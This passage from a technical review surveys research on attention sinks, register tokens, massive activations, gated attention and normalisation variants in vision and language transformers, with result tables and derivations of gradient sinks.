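Adding registers this way requires retraining the model from scratch. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found a way to add one to a model that is already trained. In a small OpenCLIP model, they traced the outliers to the feed-forward block of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active on the outlier patches. In a larger DINOv2 model, they found fewer than 25 such neurons, in the feed-forward block of layer 17. As in language models, these neurons have large output weights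 in a few fixed channels, and attention concentrates on the outliers soon after they appear.

To find these "register neurons", Jiang and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation at outlier positions over many images and kept those with the highest averages, 10 in OpenCLIP and 45 in DINOv2. Then, while the model processed an image, they copied each register neuron's highest activation to a token of their choice and set that neuron's activation on every other token to zero. The outlier moved to the chosen token, and they could arrange outliers in the shape of a heart. The same edit on random neurons had little effect, even when they copied in the register neurons' high activations.

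Jiang and colleagues also moved the outliers, without any training, to an added token that was not part of the image and started as a vector of zeros. In DINOv2, this worked about as well as trained registers.

| Measure | No registers | Four trained registers | One untrained register |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 86.3% | 86.7% | 86.3% |
| Segmentation score | 48.2 | 49.1 | 49.1 |
| Depth error (lower is better) | 0.387 | 0.382 | 0.378 |
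| Object discovery with LOST | 32.2 | 56.2 | 53.8 |

The model with trained registers came from a separate training run, so small differences in the table may have other causes. In OpenCLIP, the untrained register hardly changed the object-discovery score, which matches what Darcet and colleagues found with trained registers.

Moving the outliers also confirmed that they erase local detail. Some image classifiers fail when someone writes a misleading word on an object, and such attacks worked against OpenAI's CLIP in 50.5% of cases. When Jiang and colleagues moved the outliers onto the written words, the attacks' success rate fell to 7.5%, about the same as when they painted over the words (7.6%).

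### Which claims held across architectures

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) tested five claims from the original work. It used the same model families plus Swin and PVT, two designs that process an image at several resolutions.

Bright spots in attention maps matched high-norm tokens in the largest DINOv2, but not in general. Baxevanakis and colleagues found bright spots without matching high-norm tokens in DINOv2-L, the second largest DINOv2 they tested. This counterexample may be weak, because they measured the vectors after the last block. Jiang and colleagues found clear outliers in DINOv2-L, but the outliers' norms dropped in the last layer, much as massive activations fall near the end of a language model.

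**Size matters within the DINOv2 family, but a threshold of about 300 million parameters doesn't predict which models have high-norm tokens across families.** The large models had them, but so did small versions of DeiT-III and OpenCLIP and a PVT with 25 million parameters. The base-sized OpenCLIP had larger norms than a much bigger version. Darcet and colleagues had already noticed outliers in base-sized DeiT-III and OpenCLIP models.

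High-norm tokens appear where image patches are redundant. This pattern held in the largest DINOv2, DeiT-III and OpenCLIP models, but was weak in Swin and absent in PVT.

**Outlier tokens lose local detail and hold global information.** Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the probes to test this claim, treating the 2% of tokens with the highest norms in each model as outliers. Each table cell gives the result for ordinary tokens first and outliers second. The pixel errors are comparable only within a model.

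| Model | Position accuracy | Pixel error | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G (largest) | 45.5% / 7.6% | 337 / 926 | 50.0% / 68.3% |
| DINOv2-S (no true outliers) | 28.1% / 19.2% | 383 / 522 | 55.6% / 57.0% |
| DeiT-III, medium | 7.5% / 7.1% | 801 / 1,506 | 69.2% / 79.0% |
| OpenCLIP, base | 6.8% / 8.2% | 573 / 984 | 59.2% / 69.5% |
| Swin, small | 19.4% / 13.4% | 3,945 / 3,687 | 74.1% / 76.2% |
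| PVT-b2 | 37.8% / 100% | 3,826 / 5,132 | 69.3% / 63.5% |

In the three standard transformers with true outliers, the outliers carried more global information than other tokens, as claimed. The claim that they carry less local information held for pixel detail but not clearly for position, which DeiT-III and OpenCLIP barely encode in any of their final patch vectors. In Swin, the outliers kept slightly more pixel detail than other tokens. In PVT, they were worse for classification, and their position could be predicted from them every time. This could simply be because PVT's outliers always appear in the same place.

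Baxevanakis and colleagues found that registers remove the artifacts without hurting performance, but they could test this only on DINOv2, the one model family in their study with published versions that include registers. With registers, accuracy rose by 0.4 to 0.7 points in all four model sizes.

Patch vectors can fail to describe their own patches even when attention maps are clean. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) measured how often the patch most similar to the CLS token lay on the main object. The figure was 42.7% of images for a transformer trained on labels, 41.5% for one with registers, and 68.4% for ResNet, an older type of network that combines neighbouring pixels step by step. They argue that high norms are a late symptom of a broader shortcut, in which the model uses background patches to represent the whole image. It can do this because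 training concerns only the image as a whole, attention lets any patch collect information from the object, and most patches are background. Restricting attention to small windows in every layer raised the score from 50.1% to 59.8% but cut accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%, so the long-range attention that allows the shortcut also seems to be useful.

This account fits Darcet and colleagues' finding that masked autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing hidden patches, have no such artifacts. But a training goal for individual patches doesn't always prevent them, since DINOv2 also learns to predict masked patches and still forms outliers.

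### Storage or no-op

The idea that registers store information seems to conflict with the no-op account of attention sinks, in which the sink adds almost nothing. Part of the difference is that the causal mask prevents the first token of a text from attending to later tokens, whereas a register or an outlier patch can collect information from the whole image. However, the rest of the network may not use that information, and a probe can't test whether it does because it measures only what a vector contains.

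A third possibility is that the token supplies a constant bias, as spike tokens seem to do in Llama 2 7B. Three changes to the token's value vectors would distinguish between these explanations, as long as its keys stay the same so that it still attracts as much attention.

| Change to the value vectors | No-op | Constant bias | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set them to zero | No damage | Damage | Damage |
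| Replace them with their average over many inputs | No damage | No damage | Damage |
| Replace them with those from another input | No change | No change | Output shifts towards the other input |

Sun, Chen and colleagues ran a version of the second test on DINOv2 models with four registers. After every layer, they replaced all the register vectors with their averages over 10,000 images, so the registers could no longer carry information about the particular image. ImageNet accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in any of the four model sizes, and in the largest it stayed at 87.0%.

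Jiang and colleagues reached a similar result in an OpenCLIP model trained without registers. Setting its register neurons to zero everywhere cut accuracy from 71.3% to 55.6%. They then gave each attention head a constant extra key and value, averaged from an untrained register over 1,000 images. Accuracy returned to 71.3%, with no high-norm tokens left in any layer. The trained model's heads needed something to attend to, but it could be the same for every image.

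These results are strong evidence against storage as the main function, at least for classification, but they don't distinguish a constant bias from a no-op. In OpenCLIP, Darcet and colleagues saw the outliers in the keys and queries but not in the values, which suggests that the outliers may contribute little when other tokens attend to them. Repeating Jiang and colleagues' experiment with the constant value set to zero would test this directly.

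The image content that probes find in outlier patches could be a by-product of attention. An outlier patch attends to the rest of the image, so its vector picks up general information, but when other tokens attend to that patch, a few huge channels dominate and the rest have little influence. Classification may also be the wrong task for testing whether these tokens store image information, because the CLS token already summarises the image. Baxevanakis and colleagues trained a classifier on the CLS token and the average patch of the base-sized DINOv2, and it reached 85.1%. A second classifier that also used the registers reached 84.9%.

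A recent result from Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) doesn't fit easily with this evidence. In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, they replaced the four registers of the smallest DINOv2 with averages, one at a time. After the first replacement, the cosine similarity between the altered and original representations fell by only about 0.01. After the second it fell by about 0.50, and the same few internal features became most active whatever the image showed. That looks like a general breakdown rather than the loss of particular content, but if the registers supply a constant bias, replacing them with averages should have preserved it. When Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced all four registers in a model of the same size, accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. The new result comes from one layer of one small model, so it needs repeating.

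Some tokens can also store image content while others in the same model act as sinks. In *Registers Matter for Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers*, Starodubcev, Sudakov and colleagues (2026) studied image generators that turn noise into a picture step by step. These models have no lasting outliers among their patches, which the researchers attribute to every patch counting towards the training loss. Adding registers still improved the images, and some of the registers developed very high norms. Probes on the registers with the highest norms identified the image's category about 2% of the time, while probes on some of the others reached about 90%. In DINOv2, by contrast, the tokens with high norms did carry image content.

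### Can a language model's sink carry content?

Vision-language models pass patch vectors from a vision transformer to a language model, so researchers can test whether the language model uses what the outliers contain. In *To Sink or Not to Sink*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA-1.5 7B, whose vision transformer typically produces three to five high-norm tokens per image. In the language model, each of these tokens received about seven times as much attention as an ordinary image token. They had large activations in channels 982, 2494 and 3263, rather than in channels 1415 and 2533, where the language model's own sinks have them.

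Luo and colleagues then gave the language model only the high-norm tokens, or only the others. The high-norm tokens alone worked well for questions about the image as a whole, but leaving them out improved answers to questions about details. This is better evidence than a probe that the tokens store information, because the language model itself had to extract it. The experiment doesn't show how much the model relies on these tokens when it also has the others. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that language models largely disregard the vision transformer's sinks and form their own visual sinks, which are nearly identical from image to image.

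In text, a sink that comes after other tokens can also collect content. *Attention Sinks* (2025) describes later sinks that "tag" the tokens attending to them. Tokens that share a sink receive a similar update, and the resulting groups are still visible in deeper layers. The paper does not dispute the bias account for the first token. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) makes a similar case for image generators that use a language model to process the prompt. Their main sinks are the fixed formatting tokens of the chat template, which appear to carry meaning from the prompt.

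The first token can't do this under an ordinary causal mask. In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) let the first token attend to the whole prompt in one layer while the model processed the prompt. All other tokens kept the usual mask, and the model needed no further training.

They measured how much the first token's vector $\mathbf{x}_i$ varied over $N$ prompts, relative to its mean $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$:

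$$D = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\|\mathbf{x}_i - \bar{\mathbf{x}}\|}{\|\bar{\mathbf{x}}\|}$$

This measure can miss content in a token with massive activations. If the mean vector has a length of 1,000 and individual prompts shift the token's vector by 10, $D$ is 0.01, however informative the shifts are. A second test avoids this problem by subtracting the mean first, then checking whether the first token's vector matches the average of the other tokens in its own prompt better than any of the averages from 499 other prompts. Guessing would succeed 0.2% of the time. With the mask changed, the success rate peaked at 68% in Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 97% in Qwen3-VL 8B.

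Zhu and colleagues thus put content into a sink that had none. In Qwen3-VL, average accuracy on four tests of images and text rose from 77.3% with step-by-step prompting alone to 78.6% with the same prompting and the change. In Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 56.2% to 60.9% on four text tests. They chose the layer separately for each model and test, using a tenth of the questions, which they then excluded from the final scores.

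The first token also became a weaker sink. Its share of attention fell by 52 percentage points in Qwen3-VL but by only 2 in Llama, where accuracy improved more. The gain therefore can't depend only on freeing attention for other tokens. It may come partly from the content now stored in the first token, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Giving the first token a summary of a different prompt would help separate them, because the model's answers should shift towards that prompt if it uses the content.

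## What happens when the structures are removed or replaced

Registers hold oversized values where they do no harm. Researchers can also prevent these values from forming, either by limiting activations during training or by adding a component that performs their function. With both methods, the other parameters can adapt as training continues, unlike in a removal test.

### Limiting activations during training

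Qiu, Huang and colleagues trained two-billion-parameter models with ordinary attention and with gated attention. In both kinds, they clipped the residual stream, replacing any value beyond a threshold with the threshold itself. The table gives the final loss.

| Clipping threshold | Ordinary attention | Gated attention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.964 | 1.957 |
| 1,000 | 1.970 | 1.958 |
| 100 | Diverged | – |
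| 10 | Diverged | 1.960 |

Clipping alone doesn't ruin a model, because the gated model still worked with a limit of 10. The ordinary model seems to have needed large activations to switch its heads off, while the gated model could do so another way. Qiu, Huang and colleagues take the 0.003 rise in the gated model's loss as a sign that outlier features also help, but they give only one result per setting, so the rise could be chance.

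The divergence doesn't prove that ordinary attention needs massive activations. All the clipped models used the same high learning rate, and a lower one might have worked. TWEO, a gentler method from Su and colleagues, adds a penalty for extreme activations to the training loss. It cut the largest activations from over 10,000 to below 20, and a model trained this way in 8 bits performed about as well as one trained in 16. The difference may arise because a standard clip passes no gradient back for values beyond the threshold, whereas a penalty keeps pushing them down.

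Qiu, Huang and colleagues also limited activations indirectly, by replacing SiLU in the feed-forward blocks with a sigmoid. With SiLU, a block's output can grow with the square of its input, but a sigmoid never exceeds 1, so the output grows only in proportion to the input. With ordinary attention, this change cut the largest activation from 6,000 to 1,300 and raised the loss from 1.964 to 1.975. With gated attention, it cut the largest activation from 2,800 to 800, and the loss barely changed (1.957 to 1.955). SiLU blocks are standard in current language models, and part of their advantage may be that they make outliers easy to produce.

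### A sink inside the softmax

A sink token adds a large term to the softmax's denominator and almost nothing to the head's output. A single learned number $b$ per head can do the same. Writing $z_{ij}$ for the logit between tokens $i$ and $j$,

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{w \le i} e^{z_{iw}}}$$

Adding a learned term $e^b$ to the softmax denominator lets the weights on real tokens sum to less than one, and no token has to develop an unusual key. OpenAI's GPT-OSS has such a term. Fixing $b$ at zero gives softmax-1, which adds 1 to the denominator. Su and colleagues report that softmax-1 cut attention to the first token from 65% to 3.3%.

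*Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) reports a similar result for a learned term in models with 124 million parameters. Attention to the first token fell to 0.5%, and that token's value vector, which is unusually short in a model with a sink, returned to about normal length. In the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, the learned sink takes 34% to 48% of all attention. The learned term changes where the heads put attention they don't use, but they seem to need a no-op as much as before.

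### Gates on attention heads

A gate looks quite different from a sink, but *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) shows that a sink already works as one. Suppose the first token's value vector is zero. The output for token $i$ is then

$$\mathbf{o}_i = \sum_{j=2}^{i} \alpha_{ij}\mathbf{v}_j = (1 - \alpha_{i1}) \sum_{j=2}^{i} \beta_{ij}\mathbf{v}_j, \qquad \beta_{ij} = \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{1 - \alpha_{i1}}$$

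The weights $\beta_{ij}$ sum to one, so the second sum is what the head would output if it ignored the sink. The factor in front is a gate between 0 and 1. Dividing through by the softmax's numerators turns it into a sigmoid $\sigma$:

$$1 - \alpha_{i1} = \sigma\!\left(\log\sum_{j=2}^{i} e^{z_{ij}} - z_{i1}\right)$$

With 999 ordinary keys at a logit of 0 and a sink at 10, the gate's value is $\sigma(6.9 - 10)$, or about 0.04. The gate opens only when some ordinary key matches the query well.

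Gated attention computes a factor directly from the current token's normalised vector $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}_i$ and multiplies the head's output by it:

$$\mathbf{o}'_i = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_g \tilde{\mathbf{h}}_i) \odot \mathbf{o}_i$$

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, compared more than 30 variants in models with 15 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. Sun, Canziani and colleagues later tested several kinds of gate in their seven-billion-parameter model. Perplexities can be compared only within the same model. For the 15-billion-parameter model, the activation column shows the largest activation in each layer, averaged over layers.

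| Gate | Perplexity (15B) | Attention to first token (15B) | Activation (15B) | Perplexity (7B) | Sink ratio (7B) | Largest activation (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 46.7% | 1,053 | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| One per channel of each head | 5.761 | 4.8% | 94 | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| One per head | 5.792 | 7.3% | 98 | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Shared by all heads | 5.801 | 30.1% | 286 | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
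| Per channel, ignoring the input | 5.917 | 36.4% | 471 | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |
| Per channel, never below one half | 5.900 | 45.1% | 892 | – | – | – |
| On the value vectors | 5.820 | 29.7% | 125 | – | – | – |

Sinks nearly vanish only when the gate can do what a sink does, which is to close individual heads for individual tokens. A gate shared across heads can't close one head while leaving another open, and a gate that ignores the input can't open a head for some tokens and close it for others. The strongest evidence comes from the gate that never falls below one half. It has the same inputs and number of parameters as the best gate but can't close, and the sink is almost as strong as in the model without a gate.

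The input-independent gate multiplies each channel by a fixed number, which is a linear operation that the next weight matrix could absorb. Its better perplexity therefore can't come from added non-linearity, as Qiu, Wang and colleagues suggest, and must come from the course of training or from chance.

The perplexity figures also don't show that sinks make a model worse. In the 15-billion-parameter model, a gate shared by all heads achieved 85% of the best gate's improvement while leaving most of the sink in place. In the 7-billion-parameter model, gates removed the sinks but barely changed perplexity. Extra parameters don't explain the larger model's improvement, since adding about twice as many elsewhere lowered perplexity only to 5.964. Gates probably help mainly by letting attention compute things it otherwise couldn't.

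The benefits for stability are clearer. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model with 48 layers, Qiu, Wang and colleagues doubled the learning rate from 0.004 to 0.008. Perplexity rose from 7.42 to 9.20 with ordinary attention, but only from 7.29 to 7.33 with gates. Gated models also performed better when the researchers extended the maximum text length from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens by adjusting the position signals, without further training. On RULER, a test of long-text abilities, the gated model scored 58.8 at 128,000 tokens and the ordinary one 31.7. The two had been almost equal at 32,000 tokens before the extension. The researchers suspect that an ordinary model's sinks don't adapt to the altered position signals, but they didn't test this directly.

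The gates added less than 2% to the running time. According to *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, they also need an extra layer in each attention block, which uses more memory during training.

The 124-million-parameter models in *Abstention and Noise Filtering* are an exception. They kept a sink on the first token with both kinds of gate, and with one kind the sink was as strong as in the ungated model. These models are far smaller than the others, and differences between the gates may also affect the result. The paper treats gates and sink terms as only partly interchangeable, because both let a head abstain but a gate can also filter noise out of the information a head retrieves. A small model might learn to use its gates for filtering and keep the sink for abstaining, though this is a guess.

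### Replacing outlier features

Gated attention leaves outlier features in place, as expected if they serve RMSNorm by rescaling the other channels. Qiu, Huang and colleagues tried two ways of supplying that rescaling. One, PreAffine, multiplies each channel by a learned factor $\lambda_c$ before RMSNorm:

$$\mathrm{PreAffine}(\mathbf{h}) = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(\boldsymbol{\lambda} \odot \mathbf{h})$$

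RMSNorm's own gain can't do this because it is applied after the division by the root-mean-square. A factor applied before the division changes the root-mean-square itself. In one channel, the learned factor reached 7.19, so a value of 28 in the residual stream had the effect of a value of about 200. The gain in that channel was only 0.06, which still scaled the outlier down after the outlier had shrunk the other channels.

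The other method, GatedNorm, places a gate after RMSNorm. With $\mathbf{y}$ for the output of RMSNorm,

$$\mathrm{GatedNorm}(\mathbf{h}) = \sigma\big(\mathbf{W}_b\,\mathrm{SiLU}(\mathbf{W}_a\mathbf{y})\big) \odot \mathbf{y}$$

where $\mathbf{W}_a$ reduces the vector to 16 numbers and $\mathbf{W}_b$ expands it again. The model can then scale down any channel directly and doesn't need an outlier for the purpose. The table compares the two methods in models that already have gated attention. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks.

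| Design | Loss (2B) | Largest activation (2B) | Score in 16 bits (24B) | Score in 4 bits (24B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated attention only | 1.957 | 2,800 | 52.7 | 50.9 |
| With PreAffine | 1.954 | 640 | 53.0 | 49.8 |
| With GatedNorm | 1.951 | 430 | 54.8 | 53.4 |

PreAffine moves the outlier out of the residual stream, but the outlier reappears inside the normalisation. That may be why the PreAffine model lost the most when quantised to 4 bits, more than three points. The GatedNorm model lost less than one and a half points. Its most extreme normalisation gain was 0.73, compared with 0.004 in the model with neither method. The GatedNorm model had evidently stopped suppressing a particular channel, which is good evidence that it had stopped using an outlier to rescale the others.

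GatedNorm's better scores are weaker evidence that outliers are harmful. An outlier shrinks all the other channels by the same factor, so its closest replacement is a gate that applies a single number to the whole vector. When Qiu, Huang and colleagues tried this, it reduced outlier features about as much as GatedNorm's per-channel gate, but the model performed about as well as one with no gate after RMSNorm. The improvement therefore seems to come from controlling channels separately, which an outlier cannot do.

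### Sinks without massive activations

Deleting the BOS token's massive activation in a trained Llama 3 8B also removes the attention sinks. However, when Sun, Canziani and colleagues changed the normalisation in their seven-billion-parameter model before training it, the model formed sinks without ever having massive activations.

| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
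| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Dynamic Tanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Sandwich normalisation applies RMSNorm to a block's output as well as its input:

$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} + \mathrm{RMSNorm}\big(F(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{h}))\big)$$

RMSNorm limits each channel to 64 before the gain, so a single block can't easily add a value in the thousands. The model still formed almost as many sinks, and its perplexity was slightly better. Sun, Canziani and colleagues don't trace how these sinks arise.

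Two other changes to training also produced sinks without massive activations. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* describes an attention mask that forces a sink on the first position. This sink was stronger than in an ordinary model, but the residual stream vectors had much smaller norms. In an informal experiment with GPT-2, an independent researcher replaced each layer's output for the BOS token with a separate learned vector, so the feed-forward weights no longer had to produce a special vector for that token. The BOS token's values stayed between −3 and 3, yet it still drew substantial attention.

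The GPT-2 experiment can't show whether the override improves a model, because the ordinary models trained for comparison diverged after about eight billion tokens, perhaps due to a programming error. A few channels also dominated the learned vectors, so after normalisation these vectors could work much as massive activations do. The experiment shows that a sink doesn't need huge activations, though it may still need a distinctive vector.

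The same researcher found massive activations in Gemma 2, which also normalises the output of each block. The activations build up gradually over many layers, helped by a learned gain of about 6 in the affected channel. Sandwich normalisation therefore makes massive activations harder to form but doesn't prevent them.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues also found massive activations alongside a low sink ratio. When they trained a model with the first 1,024 positions excluded from the loss, the sink ratio was only 13.0%, but the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 38,470. This evidence is weaker because the test inputs were 64 tokens long, and the massive activations may still have supported sinks in longer texts.

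### The conflict over Dynamic Tanh

Dynamic Tanh, the last design in the normalisation table, is the channel-by-channel function that Qiu, Huang and colleagues also tried in place of RMSNorm:

$$\mathrm{DyT}(h_c) = \gamma_c \tanh(a h_c) + \beta_c$$

Here $a$, $\gamma_c$ and $\beta_c$ are learned. Tanh limits large values by keeping its output between −1 and 1, but a large value in one channel can't shrink the others. If models need outliers to rescale their channels, Dynamic Tanh should hurt performance. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found no loss in performance, but Qiu, Huang and colleagues found a large one.

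| | Sun, Canziani and colleagues | Qiu, Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 7 billion | 2 billion |
| Training tokens | 100 billion | 120 billion |
| Learning rate with RMSNorm | 0.0003 | 0.0043 |
| Learning rate with Dynamic Tanh | 0.0003 | 0.0005 |
| Result with RMSNorm | Perplexity 10.1 | Loss 1.964 (perplexity 7.1) |
| Result with Dynamic Tanh | Perplexity 10.0 | Loss 2.216 (perplexity 9.2) |

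Qiu, Huang and colleagues tried four learning rates for Dynamic Tanh. Training converged only at the lowest, 0.0005, and diverged at 0.001 and above.

The learning rate is the most likely explanation, though nobody has tested it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues compared both designs at 0.0003, a rate that suits their ordinary model and is below the range where the smaller models diverged. Qiu, Huang and colleagues compared Dynamic Tanh at a low rate with RMSNorm at a rate almost nine times as high. Too low a rate can worsen results by itself. Cutting it from 0.0003 to 0.000075 in the seven-billion-parameter model with RMSNorm raised perplexity from 10.1 to 11.8. Some of the damage that Qiu, Huang and colleagues attribute to the lost rescaling may therefore come from the low learning rate. Training their RMSNorm model at 0.0005 would show how much.

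The models also differ in size, and larger models usually need lower learning rates anyway. Details of the function, such as the starting value of $a$, could matter too.

Experiments with added gates give some support to the learning-rate explanation. With gated attention, the Dynamic Tanh model trained stably even at a learning rate of 0.0043. Its best loss was 2.041, at a rate of 0.002. A second gate after each Dynamic Tanh lowered the loss to 1.969, close to the 1.951 of the model with RMSNorm and both kinds of gate. Based on the two papers, I think rescaling mainly lets a model train at high learning rates, and matters less for how good a model trained at a low rate can become.

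That remains an inference until someone trains both designs at the same range of rates and sizes.

### Changing a model that is already trained

All these replacements were made before training. Shi and colleagues instead modified models that were already trained, masking the channels of the first token's vector that have the largest RMSNorm gains. They applied the mask in every layer after the massive activation appears and varied the share of channels masked. The table gives average scores on five benchmarks for Qwen3-4B, with the mask added either during or after fine-tuning.

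| Share of channels masked | Mask added after fine-tuning | Mask present during fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4 | – |
| 10% | 64.9 | 64.9 |
| 70% | 64.6 | 64.9 |
| 100% | 37.9 | 62.2 |

In the bottom row, masking the whole vector severely degraded the finished model, but a model fine-tuned with the same mask lost only about two points. Most of the damage therefore came from a mismatch between the masked vector and the other parameters. Even the full mask probably leaves a kind of sink. If the first token's key and value are both zero, its logit is zero, so it adds 1 to the softmax's denominator and nothing to the output, as softmax-1 does.

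The effect of masking depends heavily on which channels are masked. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two possible answers, the unmasked model scored 80.3%. Masking by gain raised this to 81.0%, masking random channels lowered it to 56.0%, and masking the channels with the largest activations lowered it to 49.2%, no better than guessing. Since a model can lose the 70% of channels with the largest gains and still work, the massive activations are probably in channels with small gains. If so, masking by gain removes mostly other content from the first token's vector and would leave the sink in place.

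The improvements are small and don't appear in every model. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the mask after fine-tuning slightly lowered all five scores that Shi and colleagues report. The largest gain was on XSTest, which tests whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests. Masking 70% of the channels, in this case only in the first affected layer, raised the score of a Qwen3-4B model fine-tuned for safety from 66.2% to 74.0%.

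Shi and colleagues tried adding gated attention to already trained models by fine-tuning. Averaged over five benchmarks, the models with gates scored lower than those given ordinary fine-tuning, at 69.8 versus 73.2 for Qwen3-4B and 71.4 versus 77.8 for Qwen3-8B. The same kind of gate improved models trained with it from the start. Su and colleagues list the need to train from scratch as a limitation of gates, learned sink terms and modified softmax functions.

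The OpenCLIP vision model is an exception to that limitation. It recovered its full accuracy without its outliers once each head had a constant key and value copied from the model's own behaviour. This replacement gave the trained heads almost the same thing they had relied on before, whereas a new gate changes every head's output and must be trained to close at the right times. Longer fine-tuning might also help, but Shi and colleagues' experiments don't establish how much would be enough.

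### Which current models use these designs

Several developers now build the replacements in from the start. According to Su and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5 use gated attention, and GPT-OSS and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash use learned sink terms.

Gates have since spread to other large open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 69 layers of linear attention and 24 layers of gated softmax attention. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, keeps the linear layers and replaces the other 24 with gated sparse attention, in which each token attends only to selected earlier tokens (Raschka, 2026, *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*). Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of published designs, also lists gated sparse attention in Tencent's 770-billion-parameter Hy4 and gated attention in a 26-billion-parameter model from November 2026.

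Developers may have chosen gates for stable training, long texts or low-precision storage, so the popularity of gates is weak evidence about whether sinks themselves do harm. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the attention designs of their strongest closed models, so we don't know how those models handle sinks. GPT-OSS shows only what OpenAI chose for a model it released openly.

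## Why training produces these structures

Gates and learned sink terms are designed to serve the function that these structures serve in ordinarily trained models. Training may produce the structures because the architecture makes them unavoidable, because gradient descent reaches some solutions more easily than others, or because the optimiser, usually AdamW, adds effects of its own.

### What the architecture leaves open

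Softmax attention needs a sink to solve Ran-Milo's trigger task, but softmax doesn't determine which token becomes the sink. In *From Attention to Activation* (2024), Kaul, Ma and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 in which the first ten tokens could all attend to one another. A sink still formed, but on the fifth token. So the causal mask explains why the sink is usually on the first token, but not why a sink forms at all.

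The architecture doesn't require massive activations, since models with extra normalisation form attention sinks without them. It also doesn't give any channel of the residual stream a special role. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) describes the underlying symmetry. If we rotate every token's vector, which mixes the channels but preserves lengths and angles, and adjust the matrices that read from and write to the residual stream to match, the network's output stays the same for every input. RMSNorm preserves this symmetry because a rotation leaves the root-mean-square unchanged, and its gains can be folded into the next weight matrix.

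In a stream with 4,096 channels, a value of 64 in one channel can therefore be spread out as a value of 1 in every channel without changing what the network computes. If trained models nearly always concentrate large values in a few channels, the cause must be how they were trained.

### How a sink could lead to a massive activation

Chen and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the cause of massive activations in the gradients. During training, the gradient on a vector measures how the loss would change if that vector changed slightly. Let $\boldsymbol{\delta}_i$ be the gradient on a head's output at token $i$. That output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so a small change to the value vector of token $s$ affects it in proportion to the attention weight $\alpha_{is}$. Adding up the effects on all later tokens gives

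$$\nabla_{\mathbf{v}_s}\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i \ge s} \alpha_{is}\,\boldsymbol{\delta}_i$$

Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens and each gives 80% of its attention to the first. The attention weights on the first token add up to about 800, and the other 999 tokens share the remaining 200, or about 0.2 each. If all the $\boldsymbol{\delta}_i$ were identical, the gradient on the first token's value vector would be about 800 times as large as a single $\boldsymbol{\delta}_i$, and about 4,000 times as large as the gradient on a typical other token's. If the $\boldsymbol{\delta}_i$ pointed in unrelated directions, they would partly cancel, and the first token's gradient would be about 25 times as large as a single $\boldsymbol{\delta}_i$.

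Chen and Yao call this concentration a gradient sink. Their first theorem splits each $\boldsymbol{\delta}_i$ into a part $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ that all tokens share and random noise. With $M_s = \sum_i \alpha_{is}$ and $S_s = \sum_i \alpha_{is}^2$,

$$M_s^2\|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|^2 \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_{\mathbf{v}_s}\mathcal{L}\|^2 \;\le\; M_s^2\|\boldsymbol{\mu}\|^2 + \sigma^2 S_s + \rho\,(M_s^2 - S_s)$$

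where $\sigma^2$ limits the variance of the noise and $\rho$ limits how far the noise of different tokens varies together. The lower limit is informative only if the gradients have a common part. If $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is zero, the theorem guarantees nothing, so the case rests mainly on measurements.

Those measurements come from Llama-style models with about 0.1 and 0.3 billion parameters. In both, the gradients on keys and values spiked at the first token, and the spike was several times larger for values than for keys. The gradient on the first token's query was exactly zero because that token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is 1 whatever its query is.

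The gradient then passes back through RMSNorm to the residual stream. If a vector becomes 100 times as long, RMSNorm's output stays the same, and a given small change to the vector has only a hundredth of its former effect. The gradient shrinks to match. With $g_{\max}$ for the largest gain,

$$\|\nabla_{\mathbf{h}}\mathcal{L}\| \;\le\; \frac{g_{\max}}{\mathrm{RMS}(\mathbf{h})}\,\|\nabla_{\tilde{\mathbf{h}}}\mathcal{L}\|$$

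where the left side counts only the gradient that comes back through this block. A massive activation of 2,000 among 4,096 channels of 0.2 weakens the gradient roughly 150-fold. In the trained models, the weakening was almost exactly proportional to the vector's length. Attention blocks greatly amplified the first token's gradient, but outside the first layer the total gradient on the residual stream hardly changed from one side of the block to the other.

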